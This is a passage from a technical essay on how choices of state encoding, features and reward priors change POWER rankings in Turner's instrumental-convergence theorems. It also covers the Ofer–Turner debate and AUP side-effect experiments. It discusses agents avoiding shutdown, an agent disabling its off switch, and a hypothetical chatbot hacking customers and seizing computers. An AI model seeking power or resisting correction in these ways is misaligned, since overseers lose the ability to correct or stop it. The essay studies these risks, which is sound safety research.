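The advantage of "go" depends on how actions are paired with states. It disappears in the third row of the table, which pairs each button with the screen it produces. The usual convention pairs a button with the screen the agent sees as it presses, which reduces the advantage but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the agent can keep pressing forever and cares only about its average reward. After "stop", it chooses between two rewards, one for each button on a blank screen, and the better one has an expected value of 2/3. After "go", there are four pairs of screen and button. The agent can always press 0, always press 1, or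 alternate, which earns the average of the two remaining rewards. The best of these three options has an expected value of 35/48, about 0.73, and "go" is best for about 56% of goals, compared with 67% when rewards depend on screens alone.

Rewards for actions become rewards for states if the state records enough about the last step. Each new state is a triple (x, a, y), meaning that the agent was in x, took action a and arrived in y. Its reward is the one the old rule gave for that step. The next triple depends only on y and the next action, so the process is still Markov. Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version in which the reward may also be random, and the state then records the reward as well. Each reward arrives one step late, so they divide it by γ to compensate.

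A common shortcut avoids the larger state by averaging the reward over possible next states. Ma and Yu give the example of a shop that can hold two items. Ordering two costs 8, each sale brings in 8, and demand is for none, one or two items with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A shop with empty shelves that orders two items therefore earns −8, 0 or 8. The shortcut replaces these with their average, 0, which hides the risk of a loss. It does not change POWER, which depends only on expected rewards.

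*Lagrangian Method for Q-Function Learning (with Applications to Machine Translation)* (2022) uses a shorter construction that adds only the latest reward to the state and returns that number as the reward. This is convenient when the goal is fixed but awkward for comparing goals, since each goal would have its own set of states. Recording the action instead keeps the same set of states for all goals.

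Any of these conversions keeps the same best policies for every goal that could be stated before, but an IID prior over the new states differs from one over the old states. In the stop/go machine, a goal about final screens gives a blank screen the same reward whether the agent last pressed 0 or 1. Once the state includes the last button, an IID prior draws those two rewards separately, and "go" falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

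### What additive state rewards cannot express

Suppose the agent collects a reward for each of the three screens, and a given screen always earns the same reward. The history 010 earns the reward for 0 twice and the reward for 1 once, so it can never beat both 000 and 111. The same is true of every other mixed history, so six of the eight histories can never be strictly best. Under an IID prior, "go" is therefore best with probability 2/3, the same as if only the final screen counted.

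If the state also shows how many presses the agent has made, rewards can make the sequence 0 first, 1 second and 0 third score highest. They still cannot make three matching screens, whether 000 or 111, score higher than every other history. Together, 000 and 111 contain each number once at every step, and so do 001 and 110, so the two pairs must earn the same total. If 000 and 111 each earned more than both 001 and 110, the first pair's total would be larger, which is impossible.

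Abel and colleagues prove that such gaps are general. A Markov reward function can depend on the present step but not on earlier history. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories, and for each kind, some environment has a task that no Markov reward function expresses. In one example, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must always move in that direction. Another has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Any Markov reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal.

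Such tasks were common in their experiments. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

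In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling and colleagues point out that these limits apply to rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the environment. They ask when additive rewards can represent preferences over streams of observations. According to the restatement of their answer in Abel and Ho's *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), the preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth requires that adding the same experience before two possible futures never reverses which is better. A preference for matching screens violates it, because the agent would rather continue with 00 than 11 after a 0, but with 11 than 00 after a 1.

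Recording the relevant part of the past can make a history-dependent reward Markov again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, small automata that record just enough of the past to do this. For matching screens, a machine needs to record only whether the screens so far were all 0, all 1 or mixed. The planning method in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) similarly attaches to each state as much history as the reward requires.

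Another remedy is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some list of Markov rewards can characterise it. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study agents that compare options by one reward and use a second only to break ties, and they give a condition under which no single reward can represent an agent's preferences. POWER averages one number per goal, so it would have to be redefined to include goals made of several rewards.

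### Writing the action log into the state

Memory makes more goals expressible and changes how many outcomes each option has. In the stop/go machine, recording just the last press removed the advantage of "go" when only the final state counts.

If the state includes a complete log of the agent's actions, each state records the action history that led to it. The agent can never return to an earlier state, because its log is now longer, and two different action sequences can never lead to the same state, so the state graph is a tree. State rewards can then express any utility over action histories if each history's utility is assigned to the state where it ends and every other state gets zero.

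If every state offers the same number of actions and transitions are deterministic, all branches that start at the same depth have the same shape. An IID prior over the logged states therefore gives all states at that depth the same POWER. In an infinite tree, all states have the same POWER regardless of depth. In a finite tree, earlier states can lead to more endings, so they have more POWER for a patient agent, but the actions available at a state still all lead to states with equal POWER. The dead end and the right room in the earlier small world would now have the same POWER if both offered two actions per step.

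### Ofer's objection and Turner's reply

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes an objection from Ofer, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety research. Suppose a student writes about every action they take on a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, the state graph becomes a tree and all the student's options have equal power. Ofer argued that a blog that affects nothing cannot make staying alive less useful. On this view, the problem is the IID prior over states, and a sensible measure of power needs a more carefully chosen prior, perhaps one that favours simple goals.

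Turner accepted the calculation but not the conclusion. He argued that the theory should reflect how someone represents states and actions, because that determines which reward functions they can express. Once the state contains a log, a reward function can reward any sequence of actions, and most such goals give the agent no reason to stay alive. Anyone who still wants the old goals can translate the old prior into the new model. The translated prior includes only reward functions that ignore the log, and under it the agent avoids shutdown as often as before. In the stop/go machine, the translated prior draws one reward for all eight "stop" histories, while the new IID prior draws a separate reward for each.

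They also argued over a chatbot that acts as a salesperson. Ofer supposed that its state was the full text of the conversation, including any messages it sent after the customer had closed the window. Turner agreed that POWER would then be constant, and said that most goals would have nothing to converge on, because no event in the world could stop the chatbot from adding text. Ofer replied that an agent rewarded for the customer's payments might still find it optimal to hack the customer and take over computers. Turner answered that this is one reward function, while instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. Ofer did not accept that "most" should mean most of the functions one can write down, since nobody expects to encounter an AI system with a goal drawn uniformly from that set.

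Turner also thought an action log was unlike ordinary records such as security footage, which an agent can't influence once it is destroyed. The log in Ofer's example keeps recording choices even after the agent is destroyed. Ofer replied with the example of a robot shut in a box, still choosing actions that affect nothing outside. The robot is effectively dead, but its POWER does not fall if the state records its choices.

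*MDPs are not subjective* answers the charge that the modeller can choose any state graph by arguing that the agent's design and environment determine the states. Engineers decide what information the policy receives and what actions it can output. In Pac-Man, someone could propose that death by the red ghost is 5 googolplex different states, but this is a claim about the agent's encoding, which anyone can check, and it is false. If it were true, and the agent's rewards could differ between those states, most goals would favour dying immediately. Another commenter objected that the arbitrary choice had only moved to the encoding, since a designer could describe Pac-Man with three states. Turner conceded that a task has no unique encoding, but held that each actual agent has a definite one.

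That reply works for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a known interface. It is less helpful for measuring a person's power, since no engineer has decided which differences a person's goals can depend on. Ofer's log is then still a problem, because someone has to decide whether it belongs in the state.

### When the present state reveals the past

Ofer pointed out that the argument works without a separate log if the agent's actions can be reconstructed from every reachable state. A world with deterministic, reversible laws has this property, except where two actions have exactly the same effect. Each action history then leads to a different world state, so rewards that can depend on the full state can also depend on the full history. Ofer thought that complex, realistic environments might often be like this, in which case an IID prior over their exact physical states would make nearly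 all of the agent's options equally powerful.

"Reversible" here means that the present determines the past, which is stronger than being able to undo an action. The agent that flips pixels can undo any flip, but the image does not show the order of its flips or whether it flipped a pixel and flipped it back. Many histories lead to the same image, and rewards on images can still favour survival.

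The agent's goals must also be able to depend on the whole state. The stop/go machine could print every press on a paper tape inside its case, so that the whole history stays readable even after "stop". If rewards depend on the tape, "stop" and "go" are equally likely to be the best first press. If they depend only on the sequence of screens, "go" is best with probability 8/9, as before. Turner noted that reversible dynamics do not remove the tendency when the agent observes only part of the world.

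### Goals about what would have happened

In another discussion with Turner, about designing AI systems that let people correct them, a commenter suggested that utilities over action-observation histories are too broad, because they can value two action sequences differently even when the sequences have identical effects. The commenter also suggested that these utilities, utilities over observation histories and rewards on states are all too narrow, because none of them can refer to what would have happened otherwise. Whether people have control over an AI system depends on what would have happened otherwise. If nobody presses the off switch, the history can be the same whether or not the switch works.

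Turner replied with a utility function that comes close. It is zero if the agent ever takes the action that disables its own correction, and otherwise equals some positive reward for the last state. An agent that maximises it would not disable its off switch, but Turner called it a hack. It rules out one specific bad action without accounting for what people could do, and manipulating them might still be optimal.

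The commenter also considered utilities over policies. A policy specifies what the agent would do even in situations that never arise, so such a utility can depend on more than the history. The commenter thought this domain was also far too broad, and the stop/go machine supports that view. For every policy that starts with "stop", there is an otherwise identical one that starts with "go". If each policy's utility is drawn independently, the best policy is equally likely to start with either action, whatever the machine does afterwards.

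## Rewards built from features, and which variables count

When every policy has its own utility, "stop" and "go" rank equally because utility can depend on so many small differences. Extra detail can also reverse a ranking. Suppose option A leads to a bare room where the agent can only sweep dust into one of five patterns. Option B leads to a workshop with a clean floor, where it can make a chair, a table or a shelf. In both places the result lasts forever, and the agent is patient enough to care only about that result.

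If every detailed state has its own reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the n/(n + 1) rule gives A, the bare room, a POWER of 5/6, which is higher than B's 3/4. If rewards cannot depend on dust, A's five dust patterns share one reward, so its POWER drops to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4. Merging states so that they have the same reward under every goal is a form of coarse-graining.

| How the modeller treats dust | Outcomes under A | Outcomes under B | POWER of A | POWER of B | Probability that A is best |
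|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust counts | 5 | 3 | 5/6 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| Dust does not count | 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Dust counts, and the workshop has it too | 5 | 15 | 5/6 | 15/16 | 1/4 |

In the last row, each piece of furniture can also come with any of the five dust patterns, and B leads again. Adding detail doesn't change the order when it splits every outcome into the same number of versions. The order reverses in the first row because only the bare room has dust.

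Rewards can also depend partly on dust. If each detailed state's reward is the average of two uniform draws, one for the outcome and one for the exact state, A has POWER 2/3 and B has 0.675, so they are almost equal. A, the bare room, has more POWER than B only when slightly more than half of the reward depends on the dust.

The result of counting permutations depends on which list of states is used. In the detailed list, A's five states contain a copy of B's three, so in every orbit at least as many reward functions favour A as favour B. In the merged list, B's three outcomes contain three separate copies of A's one, so at least three quarters of the reward functions in every orbit favour B, ignoring ties.

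### The principle of indifference

Probability theory has an old problem of the same kind. The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no known reason to favour one. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton retells an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book's cover has no more reason to expect red than not-red, so red gets probability 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, so three mutually exclusive colours have a total probability of 3/2.

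One repair is to apply the principle only to the finest division of the possibilities. For rewards, this would mean always using the most detailed states, and so ranking the bare room above the workshop. Norton objects that some quantities have no finest division. Colours, for example, form a continuous spectrum, and assigning equal probabilities to equal ranges of wavelength assigns unequal probabilities to equal ranges of frequency. The ranges from 400 to 500 and from 600 to 700 nanometres are equally wide in wavelength, but the first is more than twice as wide in frequency.

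Even a system with a finest division may have two equally natural ways of grouping its parts. Norton's example is a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares and columns of the same lengths. If a hidden counter is equally likely to be in each row, the top and bottom squares have probability 1/5 each. Both are in the central column, which therefore has a probability of at least 2/5, but indifference over columns would give it 1/5.

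Changing which variables the reward depends on can reverse a ranking of power on the same board. Suppose one machine can put the counter on any square of the central column, and another on any square of the central row. If rewards depend only on the counter's row, the first machine can choose among five rewards and has POWER 5/6, while the second can get only one reward and has POWER 1/2. If rewards depend only on the column, the values swap. If each square has its own reward, both machines have POWER 5/6.

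Norton's solution is to stop representing complete ignorance by probabilities. Instead, every outcome or combination of outcomes that is neither certain nor impossible gets the same degree of support. This removes the contradiction, but POWER would be undefined because there would be no probabilities for averaging optimal values. Anyone who wants the average needs some other reason for choosing one description of the outcomes.

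### One variable with many values, or two with a few

Rows and columns are two variables, and options often differ in which variables they let an agent control. Suppose option A lets the agent set a variable X to any of 16 values, while a second variable, Y, stays fixed. Option B lets it set X and Y to any of 3 values each. The agent chooses once, and the setting lasts.

If each joint state, meaning each pair of values, has its own even draw, A offers 16 rewards and B offers 9. Their POWER is 16/17 and 9/10, so A leads. Suppose instead that the reward adds a part for X and a part for Y, with equal weights:

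R = ½u(X) + ½v(Y),

where u and v assign an independent even draw to each value of their variable. The agent can now choose the best value of each variable separately. A gets the best of 16 draws for X but a single draw for Y, while B gets the best of three for both:

POWER(A) = ½ · 16/17 + ½ · 1/2 ≈ 0.72

POWER(B) = ½ · 3/4 + ½ · 3/4 = 0.75.

B leads, although it reaches fewer joint states. If X has weight w and Y has weight 1 − w, B stays at 3/4, and A has

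w · 16/17 + (1 − w)/2.

This exceeds 3/4 when w is greater than 17/30, or about 0.57, so a modest shift of weight toward X ranks A first again. Choosing equal weights also applies the principle of indifference, this time to variables. A modeller who listed X twice under different names and weighted each name the same as Y would put two thirds of the weight on X and rank A first.

With several variables, POWER is the sum of wᵢ · nᵢ/(nᵢ + 1), where nᵢ is the number of values the agent can choose for variable i and wᵢ is that variable's weight. When the weights are equal, an extra value adds more POWER for a variable with few available values than for one with many. For the agent in A, a seventeenth value of X would add about 0.0016, while a second value of Y would add 0.083, or 51 times as much. If rewards were assigned to joint states instead, the second value of Y would add only about nine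 times as much as the seventeenth value of X.

A variable absent from the features adds nothing to an option's POWER. Suppose option B also let the agent set a third variable, Z, to any of a million values. The agent could then reach nine million joint states, and if each had a separate reward, B's POWER would be almost 1. If rewards depended only on X and Y, B's POWER would remain at 0.75.

Additive rewards also cannot represent any goal that concerns a combination, such as X and Y matching, whatever their common value. This is for the same reason that rewards added up screen by screen could not favour three matching screens. Whether A or B is more powerful therefore depends partly on whether people want particular things or particular combinations of things.

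### Copies among features

Designers nearly always build rewards from features, as with the item weights in Montezuma's Revenge. Turner writes the utility of an outcome o as

u(o) = feat(o) · α,

where feat(o) is a list of numbers that describes the outcome, α is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Two outcomes with the same feature list always have the same utility, so an option is now a set of feature lists. To compare options, one permutes the weights and looks for a copy of one set of lists inside the other.

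In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go left or right from a starting square and then stay where it arrives. The left side has a square marked with a triangle and a plain square. The right side has a square with a circle, a square with a star and another plain square. If every square has its own reward, the three squares on the right contain a copy of the two on the left, so at least half of the reward functions in every orbit favour going right.

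If the reward depends only on the shape under the agent, the left offers the lists (1, 0, 0) for the triangle and (0, 0, 0) for the plain square. The right offers (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Swapping the triangle's weight with either the circle's or the star's turns the left set into part of the right set. The guaranteed share rises to 2/3 because every plain square now earns zero, so a second copy of the left set needs only a second shape on the right. If the plain squares had their own rewards, two separate copies would need four squares on the right.

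Features can also weaken the tendency. If the only features are "dead" and "alive", death and survival each have one feature list, so permuting the weights favours each equally often. In the same world, giving each state its own reward might favour survival by 1,000 to 1 or more.

The X and Y example shows that the theorem may not apply at all. With a feature for each value of each variable, A offers 16 lists and B offers 9, so B cannot contain a copy of A. All of A's lists share the entry for the fixed value of Y, but no entry is common to all of B's. A therefore cannot contain a copy of B either, although it did on joint states.

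### When featurizing commutes with a symmetry

Turner proves a condition under which a copy among states guarantees a copy among features. Let P be the matrix that swaps the states, F the matrix whose columns are the states' feature lists, and P_f a matrix that swaps features. The condition is

P_f F = F P.

Featurizing must commute with the symmetry, meaning that swapping the states and then computing their features gives the same result as computing the features and then swapping them. If a lists the outcome probabilities of an option in the smaller set, its features are Fa, and swapping them gives P_f Fa, which equals FPa. Since Pa is an option in the larger set, the swapped features also belong to an option in that set. Turner proves this for a single swap and conjectures that it extends to several.

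The shape features meet the condition because swapping the triangle square with the circle square, and one plain square with the other, has the same effect as swapping the features "triangle" and "circle". Features that leave out dust do not meet it. Copying the workshop's three states into the bare room requires swapping the chair, the table and the shelf with three of the dust patterns. Without dust, those three patterns share the single feature "bare room", and no reordering of features can turn it into chair, table and shelf at once. The bare room's advantage among states is therefore not guaranteed to carry over to features, and here it disappears.

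The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the workshop's three states cannot contain a copy of the bare room's five, but when dust no longer counts, the workshop's features contain a copy of the bare room's single feature.

Turner also gives examples in which the reward depends on the agent's coordinates:

R = α₁x + α₂y.

The agent starts at (0, 0). In one grid, going up leads only to (0, 1), while going right makes (1, 0) available. Swapping the two weights turns any goal that favours going up into one that favours going right, so at least half of every orbit favours going right.

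In another grid, the left offers the squares (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and the right offers (1, 0) and (1, 1). Each side has two squares, so neither has an advantage when every square has its own reward. With coordinate features, the sides are no longer copies of each other, because no reordering of x and y turns −1 into 1. If both weights are −1, the agent goes left. Swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so the entire orbit favours the left and no guarantee in favour of the right is possible.

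Comparing the best square on each side shows that the agent goes right exactly when 2α₁ + α₂ is positive. It always goes right if both weights are positive, and never if both are negative. If the prior is symmetric about zero, each side is best for half of the goals. Allowing sign changes as well as swaps would restore the symmetry, but this assumes that a designer is as likely to penalise a large x as to reward it.

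The signs of the weights also matter in larger games. Turner considers an agent trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, the agent learns to gather as much of that resource as it can. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away, after which it is indifferent to losing the game.

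A commenter doubted that negative weights remove the reason to seek power, because an agent that starts with a large stock to get rid of might first build up its base to spend faster, or cripple an opponent who could interfere. Turner agreed that this could happen in a modified game. In the actual game, the agent starts with so little that it can spend everything on one or two units. Whether control is useful therefore depends on what the agent starts with and who can stop it, as well as on the weights.

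### Which goals are plausible

Choosing the features, or the signs of their weights, limits the goals a designer could write. Turner and Tadepalli's closure condition, which requires permuted parameters to stay in the allowed set, covers any such limit. Whenever a plausible goal favours the smaller option set A, each of the n permutations must turn it into a plausible goal that favours the larger set B.

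The set of plausible goals does not have to contain every permutation of its members. For each goal that favours A, n permuted goals must also be plausible. Goals that favour B have no such requirement, so adding more of them cannot break the guarantee.

This asymmetry makes the condition easier to meet than it may seem. Few people would reward a delivery robot for being switched off. If someone did, swapping that reward with the reward for delivering parcels would produce a more ordinary goal than the original. The condition may fail when the swap turns an ordinary goal into a strange one. Turner expected, but did not prove, that people's ways of specifying objectives would be flexible enough for closure to hold where it should.

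Closure also explains why "go" no longer had an advantage over "stop" in the stop/go machine once utilities could depend on actions. The swap that keeps the two options equal gives the eight "stop" histories different utilities, which is impossible when utilities depend only on screens.

### Features in learning algorithms

Some learning algorithms prepare for many goals at once, which requires choosing features in advance. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that handle every reward that is a weighted sum of a finite set of known features. When a reward is not such a sum, a common approach is to replace it with its projection, the nearest weighted sum of those features, and follow the best policy for the projection.

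This shortcut implicitly assumes a prior over goals. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) proves that the shortcut is optimal on average if rewards are white noise, which roughly means that each state's reward is drawn independently at random. It is generally not optimal under other priors, such as one in which the goal is to reach a randomly chosen state.

The best features may depend less on the prior than the best way of using them does. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) compares three models of future tasks: a random Gaussian reward function, a single random goal state, and a few random rewards scattered over the states. The same features give the best expected performance under all three. This suggests that an environment's dynamics can make some features better than others for quite different kinds of goal. But all three models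 require a rule for drawing states at random, and that rule could treat five dust patterns as five states or as one.

### Random goals as a protection against side effects

Turner's penalty for changing an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals is older than the theorems about power. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, called the method attainable utility preservation (AUP). They wanted, for example, to stop a factory robot from breaking expensive equipment before its designers could correct its reward. The penalty is subtracted from the agent's ordinary reward:

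R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here R is the reward for the main task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the best value attainable under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The auxiliary goals came from the same uniform IID prior as in the earlier examples. The designers did not have to say what counted as a side effect.

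The experiments used five small grid worlds. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding one side effect: pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling its off switch, or blocking a pallet on its way to a human. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards. The default settings were 30 auxiliary goals, λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996. The table lists the results of changing parts of the method.

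| Version | How it differs | Worlds it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Compares acting now with waiting, and looks nine steps ahead | None |
| Model-free AUP | Looks only one step ahead | Off switch |
| Decreases only | Does not penalise gains in ability | Off switch |
| Starting-state baseline | Compares the present with the start | Off switch, pallet |
| Inaction baseline | Compares the present with never having acted | Vase |
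| Relative reachability | One goal per state, decreases only, inaction baseline | Off switch, vase |
| Standard learner | No penalty | Crate, human, off switch |

A penalty on decreases alone does not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, because staying on increases its ability to pursue almost any goal. Looking only one step ahead also makes the penalty for disabling the switch small. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 on every step the agent remains on, a one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1 before scaling, while a comparison with shutdown gives 250. With the inaction baseline, an agent that has rescued the vase puts it back on the belt to recreate the world in which the agent never acted.

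Relative reachability, an earlier method by other researchers, uses a different goal space, in which each goal is to reach one particular state. Turner and colleagues nevertheless attribute its failures to its baseline and its rule of penalizing only decreases, and they expected it to pass all five tests with both changed. In these small worlds, whether the method used random rewards or one goal per state apparently mattered less than how the penalty compared acting with waiting.

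Only five random goals were needed. If ability at one goal were unrelated to ability at another, the agent would probably have needed a huge number of goals before one happened to discourage the right side effects, so the researchers concluded that optimal values are correlated across goals. When the penalty was set too high (λ above 1), the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal would have ended the episode and meant giving up every auxiliary goal at once.

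### A learned feature as the auxiliary goal

A random reward for every state is impractical in a world with billions of states, since the agent could not learn how to pursue it. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a learned feature instead. They used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Its reward does not depend on green patterns, and the side-effect score measures how far those patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent.

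The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used the resulting screens to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each screen into a short code and reconstruct the screen from that code. The code was a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to pursue this reward, then 3.9 million steps learning the main task under the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

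A second version replaced the autoencoder with a random projection, which multiplies the parts of a shrunken screen by random weights and adds the results. The baseline below is PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without any penalty.

| Task | Side effects with the learned feature, relative to PPO | Reward with the learned feature | Result with the random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 27.8% | Higher than PPO | More side effects and less reward than the learned feature |
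| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same as PPO | About the same as PPO on both |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO | Slightly worse than the learned feature on both |
| Build patterns, cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO | 52% of PPO's side effects, same reward as the learned feature |

Both versions average over a goal space that contains only one goal. Both goals come from the same screens, and neither was chosen to protect green patterns, but the learned feature reduced side effects more in every task. So the choice of feature matters even among features that contain no information about the right goal. The agent could destroy green cells without penalty if doing so affected nothing the auxiliary reward depended on. Turner and colleagues suggest that this rarely happens, because destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of many different rewards.

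A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting screen protected green cells better than AUP in two of the tasks where little moved by itself, though the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

More elaborate goal spaces did not help. In a sweep on the easy building task, the researchers varied the length of the code from 1 to 64 numbers and the number of auxiliary rewards from 1 to 8. Longer codes usually led to more side effects, perhaps because rewards based on them were harder to learn. The method also did poorly with more than two auxiliary rewards. This surprised the researchers, since extra rewards had helped in the grid worlds, and they could not explain why one was enough. With the default settings, the agent earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half of its side effects. At the largest values of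 λ, agents stopped moving.

These results support using a single learned feature in SafeLife, but they are weaker evidence for other settings. In the main comparison, the researchers tested agents on the levels used for training, and the results varied noticeably between sets of levels. In the sweep, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although every AUP setting still caused fewer than PPO.

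Later proposals made the choice of goals more explicit. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, so defining side effects becomes a matter of defining those tasks. Turner later formalised the problem as a game in which a human reveals the goal only after the agent starts acting. Until then, the agent does best to maximise its expected performance over the plausible goals, so its caution depends on which goals count as plausible. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, concludes that even defining low impact raises many theoretical and practical problems. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace auxiliary values with arbitrary scores from a group of overseers. An action is not penalised if every overseer scores it the same as a cautious default.

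## Bounds and the shape of the goal distribution

After deciding what rewards attach to and which features they depend on, a modeller still has to choose how often large rewards occur. Most of the examples so far used rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This is convenient, but other priors that also treat every state alike can rank the same options differently.

### Why POWER needs bounded rewards

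Turner and colleagues define POWER only for priors with bounded support, which means that every reward lies between two fixed numbers, b and c. Without these bounds, the average over goals may not exist. Suppose the chance that a reward exceeds x is 1/x, for every x from 1 upward. Half of all draws then lie between 1 and 2, a quarter between 2 and 4, an eighth between 4 and 8, and so on. Each of these infinitely many ranges adds at least 1/2 to the average, so the average is infinite. In the small world with a dead end and two rooms, the dead end and the right room would both have infinite POWER, so POWER could not rank them. Optimality probability avoids this problem because it doesn't measure the size of rewards.

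Bounded support is sufficient to keep the averages finite, but it isn't necessary. Rewards drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 have no upper limit, but extreme values are so rare that the averages are still finite. With these rewards, a patient agent has POWER 0 in the dead end and about 0.56 in the right room.

POWER is a weighted average of future rewards, so it cannot exceed the highest reward in the world, averaged over goals. This ceiling depends on the prior. It is n/(n + 1) when the rewards of n states are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, which gives 0.89 for the small world's eight states. If each state is instead worth 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, no state is worth anything under 43% of goals, so the ceiling is 0.57.

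The limit of 1 − γ on how much POWER can differ between neighbouring states, which holds for rewards between 0 and 1, also comes from the bounds. If the agent can step from s to s′ for certain, then in s it can always move to s′ and do there whatever is best, so

V\*(s) ≥ R(s) + γV\*(s′).

Putting this into the definition of POWER gives

POWER(s) ≥ γ · POWER(s′) + (1 − γ) · E[R(s′)].

POWER(s) is therefore lower than POWER(s′) by at most (1 − γ) times the difference between POWER(s′) and the average reward of s′. POWER(s′) and that average both lie between b and c, so the gap is at most (c − b)(1 − γ). If the agent can also move from s′ back to s in one step with certainty, the same limit applies in the other direction.

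A patient agent's POWER is almost the same in two such neighbours for any prior within those bounds, because even an agent in s whose only goal is to be in s′ can get there on the next step. But the limit on the difference depends on the most extreme rewards the prior allows, however rare they are. If nearly all rewards are below 1 but a few reach 1,000, the limit at γ = 0.99 is about 10, which rules out very little.

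### Certain outcomes keep their order

When a patient agent's options are sets of certain outcomes, and it can pick any outcome in the set and keep it forever, every IID prior ranks the sets by size unless the prior always gives the same reward. If rewards vary, there is a threshold that a draw sometimes exceeds and sometimes does not. When a set gains an outcome, there is some chance that the new outcome's reward exceeds the threshold and none of the others do. The best reward rises in that case and never falls, so the average best reward increases.

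The table gives the average best reward for three IID priors. In the lower two rows, each outcome is worth either 1 or 0.

| Prior for each outcome | 1 outcome | 2 outcomes | 4 outcomes | 8 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even between 0 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.889 |
| Worth 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.344 | 0.570 |
| Worth 1 with probability 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 1.000 |

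The values in all three rows increase from left to right, but at very different rates. A second option provides nearly all the remaining possible gain when good outcomes are common, but when they are rare, each new option adds almost as much as the one before. If an outcome is worth 1 with probability 0.01, the hundredth option adds about 0.0037, roughly 37 times what it adds under uniform draws.

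Permuting states explains this agreement more generally. Permutations leave an IID prior unchanged, so it is the only member of its orbit, and any ranking that holds for most members of every orbit must hold for every IID prior. For example, the right room has at least as much POWER as the left under every IID prior. Changing the shape of an IID prior can therefore reverse a ranking only where the permutation theorem does not establish one.

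### A lottery whose rank depends on the prior

Such a case can arise when an option involves chance. Option A lets the agent choose between two guaranteed outcomes. Option B depends on a fair coin toss. On heads the agent gets one fixed outcome, and on tails it chooses among four. Again the agent is patient and keeps the result forever.

The POWER of A is the average value of the best of two draws. The POWER of B is halfway between the average value of one draw and the average value of the best of four.

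| Prior for each outcome | POWER of A | POWER of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.650 | A |
| Worth 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.222 | B |
| Worth 1 with probability 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.950 | A |

B offers more outcomes on average, 2.5 against 2, but may leave the agent with only one. B has more POWER exactly when going from two outcomes to four adds more than going from one to two. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, these steps add 0.133 and 0.167, so A has more POWER. If each outcome is instead worth 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, they add 0.154 and 0.090, so B has more. With rewards of 1 or 0, B leads whenever the probability of a 1 is below about 0.38, and A leads above that.

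Every prior in the table is IID, so each treats all states alike. Since these priors rank A and B differently, neither option can have at least as much POWER for most members of every orbit. The theorem cannot rank A and B because each of A's outcomes is certain, while each of B's is a coin toss between two outcomes, and reordering the states cannot turn one kind into the other.

The choice of bounds can determine which option is more powerful, even when its only purpose is to make the average finite. Under the earlier prior, in which a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x, replacing every reward above some cap with the cap itself makes POWER finite. With a cap of 2, A has POWER 1.89 and B has 1.84. With a cap of 100, A has 9.22 and B has 10.38. The order changes at a cap of about 5.

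### When the average and the count disagree

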